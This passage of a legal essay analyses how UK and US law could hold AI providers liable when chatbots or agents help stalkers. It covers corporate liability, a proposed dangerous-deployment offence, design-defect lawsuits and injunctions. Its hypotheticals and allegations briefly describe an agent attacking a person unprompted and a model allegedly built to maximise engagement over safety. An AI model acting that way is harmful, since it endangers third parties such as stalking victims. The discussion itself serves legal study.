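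A court could infer that intention from a product built for stalking. Inferring it would be much harder with a general-purpose model, but McGlynn and colleagues think it may be possible if the provider learns that many people are using its product to plan stalking and does nothing. Courts can find that a person intended a result if that person foresaw it as virtually certain. The provider would need to know only the type of crime, not the victim's name. However, there must be a crime to assist, so the provider would not be liable on this basis when an agent attacks somebody unprompted.

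Proving the company's own state of mind is also a problem. When McGlynn and colleagues wrote in March 2026, prosecutors generally had to find one guilty person senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will", and at a large company such a person seldom deals with reports of abuse.

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 relaxed this rule on 29 June. A company now commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority, according to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's summary. Previously this applied only to listed economic crimes (CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their role in running a substantial part of the organisation, not their title. A head of trust and safety might therefore qualify.

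Good compliance procedures are not a defence for companies, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). But the prosecution must still prove that a senior manager committed the offence. If 50 employees each made a defensible decision and together produced an agent that helps stalkers, the company has committed no crime under this rule. The employee who reads a victim's email will usually be too junior to make the company liable.

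American providers may also have some protection if their managers work abroad. Comsure's *UK corporate criminal liability to be significantly extended for senior staff* reports that when a manager acted wholly outside the UK, the company is liable only if it would have been guilty of an offence for doing the same acts itself in the same place.

### The proposed offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues propose a new offence for people or companies that make available a chatbot with a substantial risk of producing certain harmful content, including content that helps a user commit a "priority offence" such as stalking. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind, but defendants would have a defence if they had taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk, such as testing the chatbot before release and fixing problems afterwards. The maximum sentence would be five years,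 and victims could also sue.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it judges the company's precautions as a whole, so the company can be held liable even when responsibility is spread across many employees. McGlynn and colleagues compare it to the offence of dangerous driving and to the existing corporate offence of failing to prevent bribery.

The term "substantial risk" may cover almost every popular chatbot. If one user in a million used a chatbot to stalk someone, a chatbot with 100 million users would have 100 such cases. Liability would then depend almost entirely on what counts as reasonable steps, and the proposal is inconsistent about who must prove them. McGlynn and colleagues explain that a company would only have to produce enough evidence of its precautions, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence. But their draft requires the defendant "to prove"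 the defence.

The draft also fits agents poorly. It covers serious harm to users and help with offences that users commit. Shambaugh was not a user, so if the operator committed no offence, the draft would not cover the attack on him. Its definition of a chatbot requires a mainly conversational interface, which might also exclude an agent that works in the background. Parliament could fix both problems by covering agents explicitly and including harm to third parties.

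### Suing the provider

In the United States, a victim who sues a provider for negligence must show that it owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and harmed her as a result. If she sues for defective design, she must instead show that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm.

Doe's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the design theory. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) reports her allegation that the company redesigned GPT-4o to put engagement ahead of safety and instructed it to "never change or quit the conversation". A similar theory succeeded in March 2026, when a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube to encourage addictive use. But unlike the plaintiff in that case, who was harmed by her own use, Doe says someone else's use harmed her.

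That makes causation a central dispute. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, told the Daily Journal that causation was "very attenuated". OpenAI could argue, for example, that the man made his own decisions between the chats and the threats. Nathan Mubasher, another outside lawyer, thought the decision to restore the man's account would be much harder to defend than the model's behaviour. He also thought the complaint's most viable new theory was the one based on the fake clinical reports. Agents could make causation easier to prove. If OpenAI's own system had sent the reports, there would have been fewer human decisions between the product and the harm.

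Providers can also argue that they have no duty to protect strangers from their users' crimes, or that software is a service and not a product. Another possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That defence is weak for chatbots, because the model composes its own text, but a company would have a better argument if its agent had merely repeated an address from a data broker's page. Providers could also invoke the First Amendment. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

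English claimants face similar uncertainty. McGlynn and colleagues note that courts have not yet decided whether providers owe a duty of care to the public. They suggest an analogy with an old case in which someone was held liable for leaving horses unattended in a busy street. British product liability law appears to cover only physical products, whereas the EU has extended its own to software.

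### What the law can do in practice

Most stalking cases never reach a court. In 2019, only 29 per cent of American stalking victims reported the crime to the police. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 2261A*, which tracks federal enforcement, counted 40 prosecutions and 34 convictions under the stalking statute in the fiscal year up to March 2026. Even twice as many prosecutions would be very few compared with 3.4 million victims a year, though states handle most stalking cases.

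Unless an agent can be traced to the person running it, there is nobody to charge or sue. About two thirds of victims know their stalker, so there will often be a suspect, but police must still prove that the suspect was running the agent. In England, they can get a warrant to search a suspected stalker's home, where a laptop may contain the agent's log and the suspect's instructions to it. They would need to move quickly, because an operator can delete both.

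If the victim can identify the operator, a court order may be the most useful remedy. A judge could order Rob to switch off any agent that searches for Dana or contacts her, and not to start another. Breaking an English harassment injunction without reasonable excuse is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors would not have to prove that Rob meant to frighten her, so having given the agent only a vague instruction would protect him much less.
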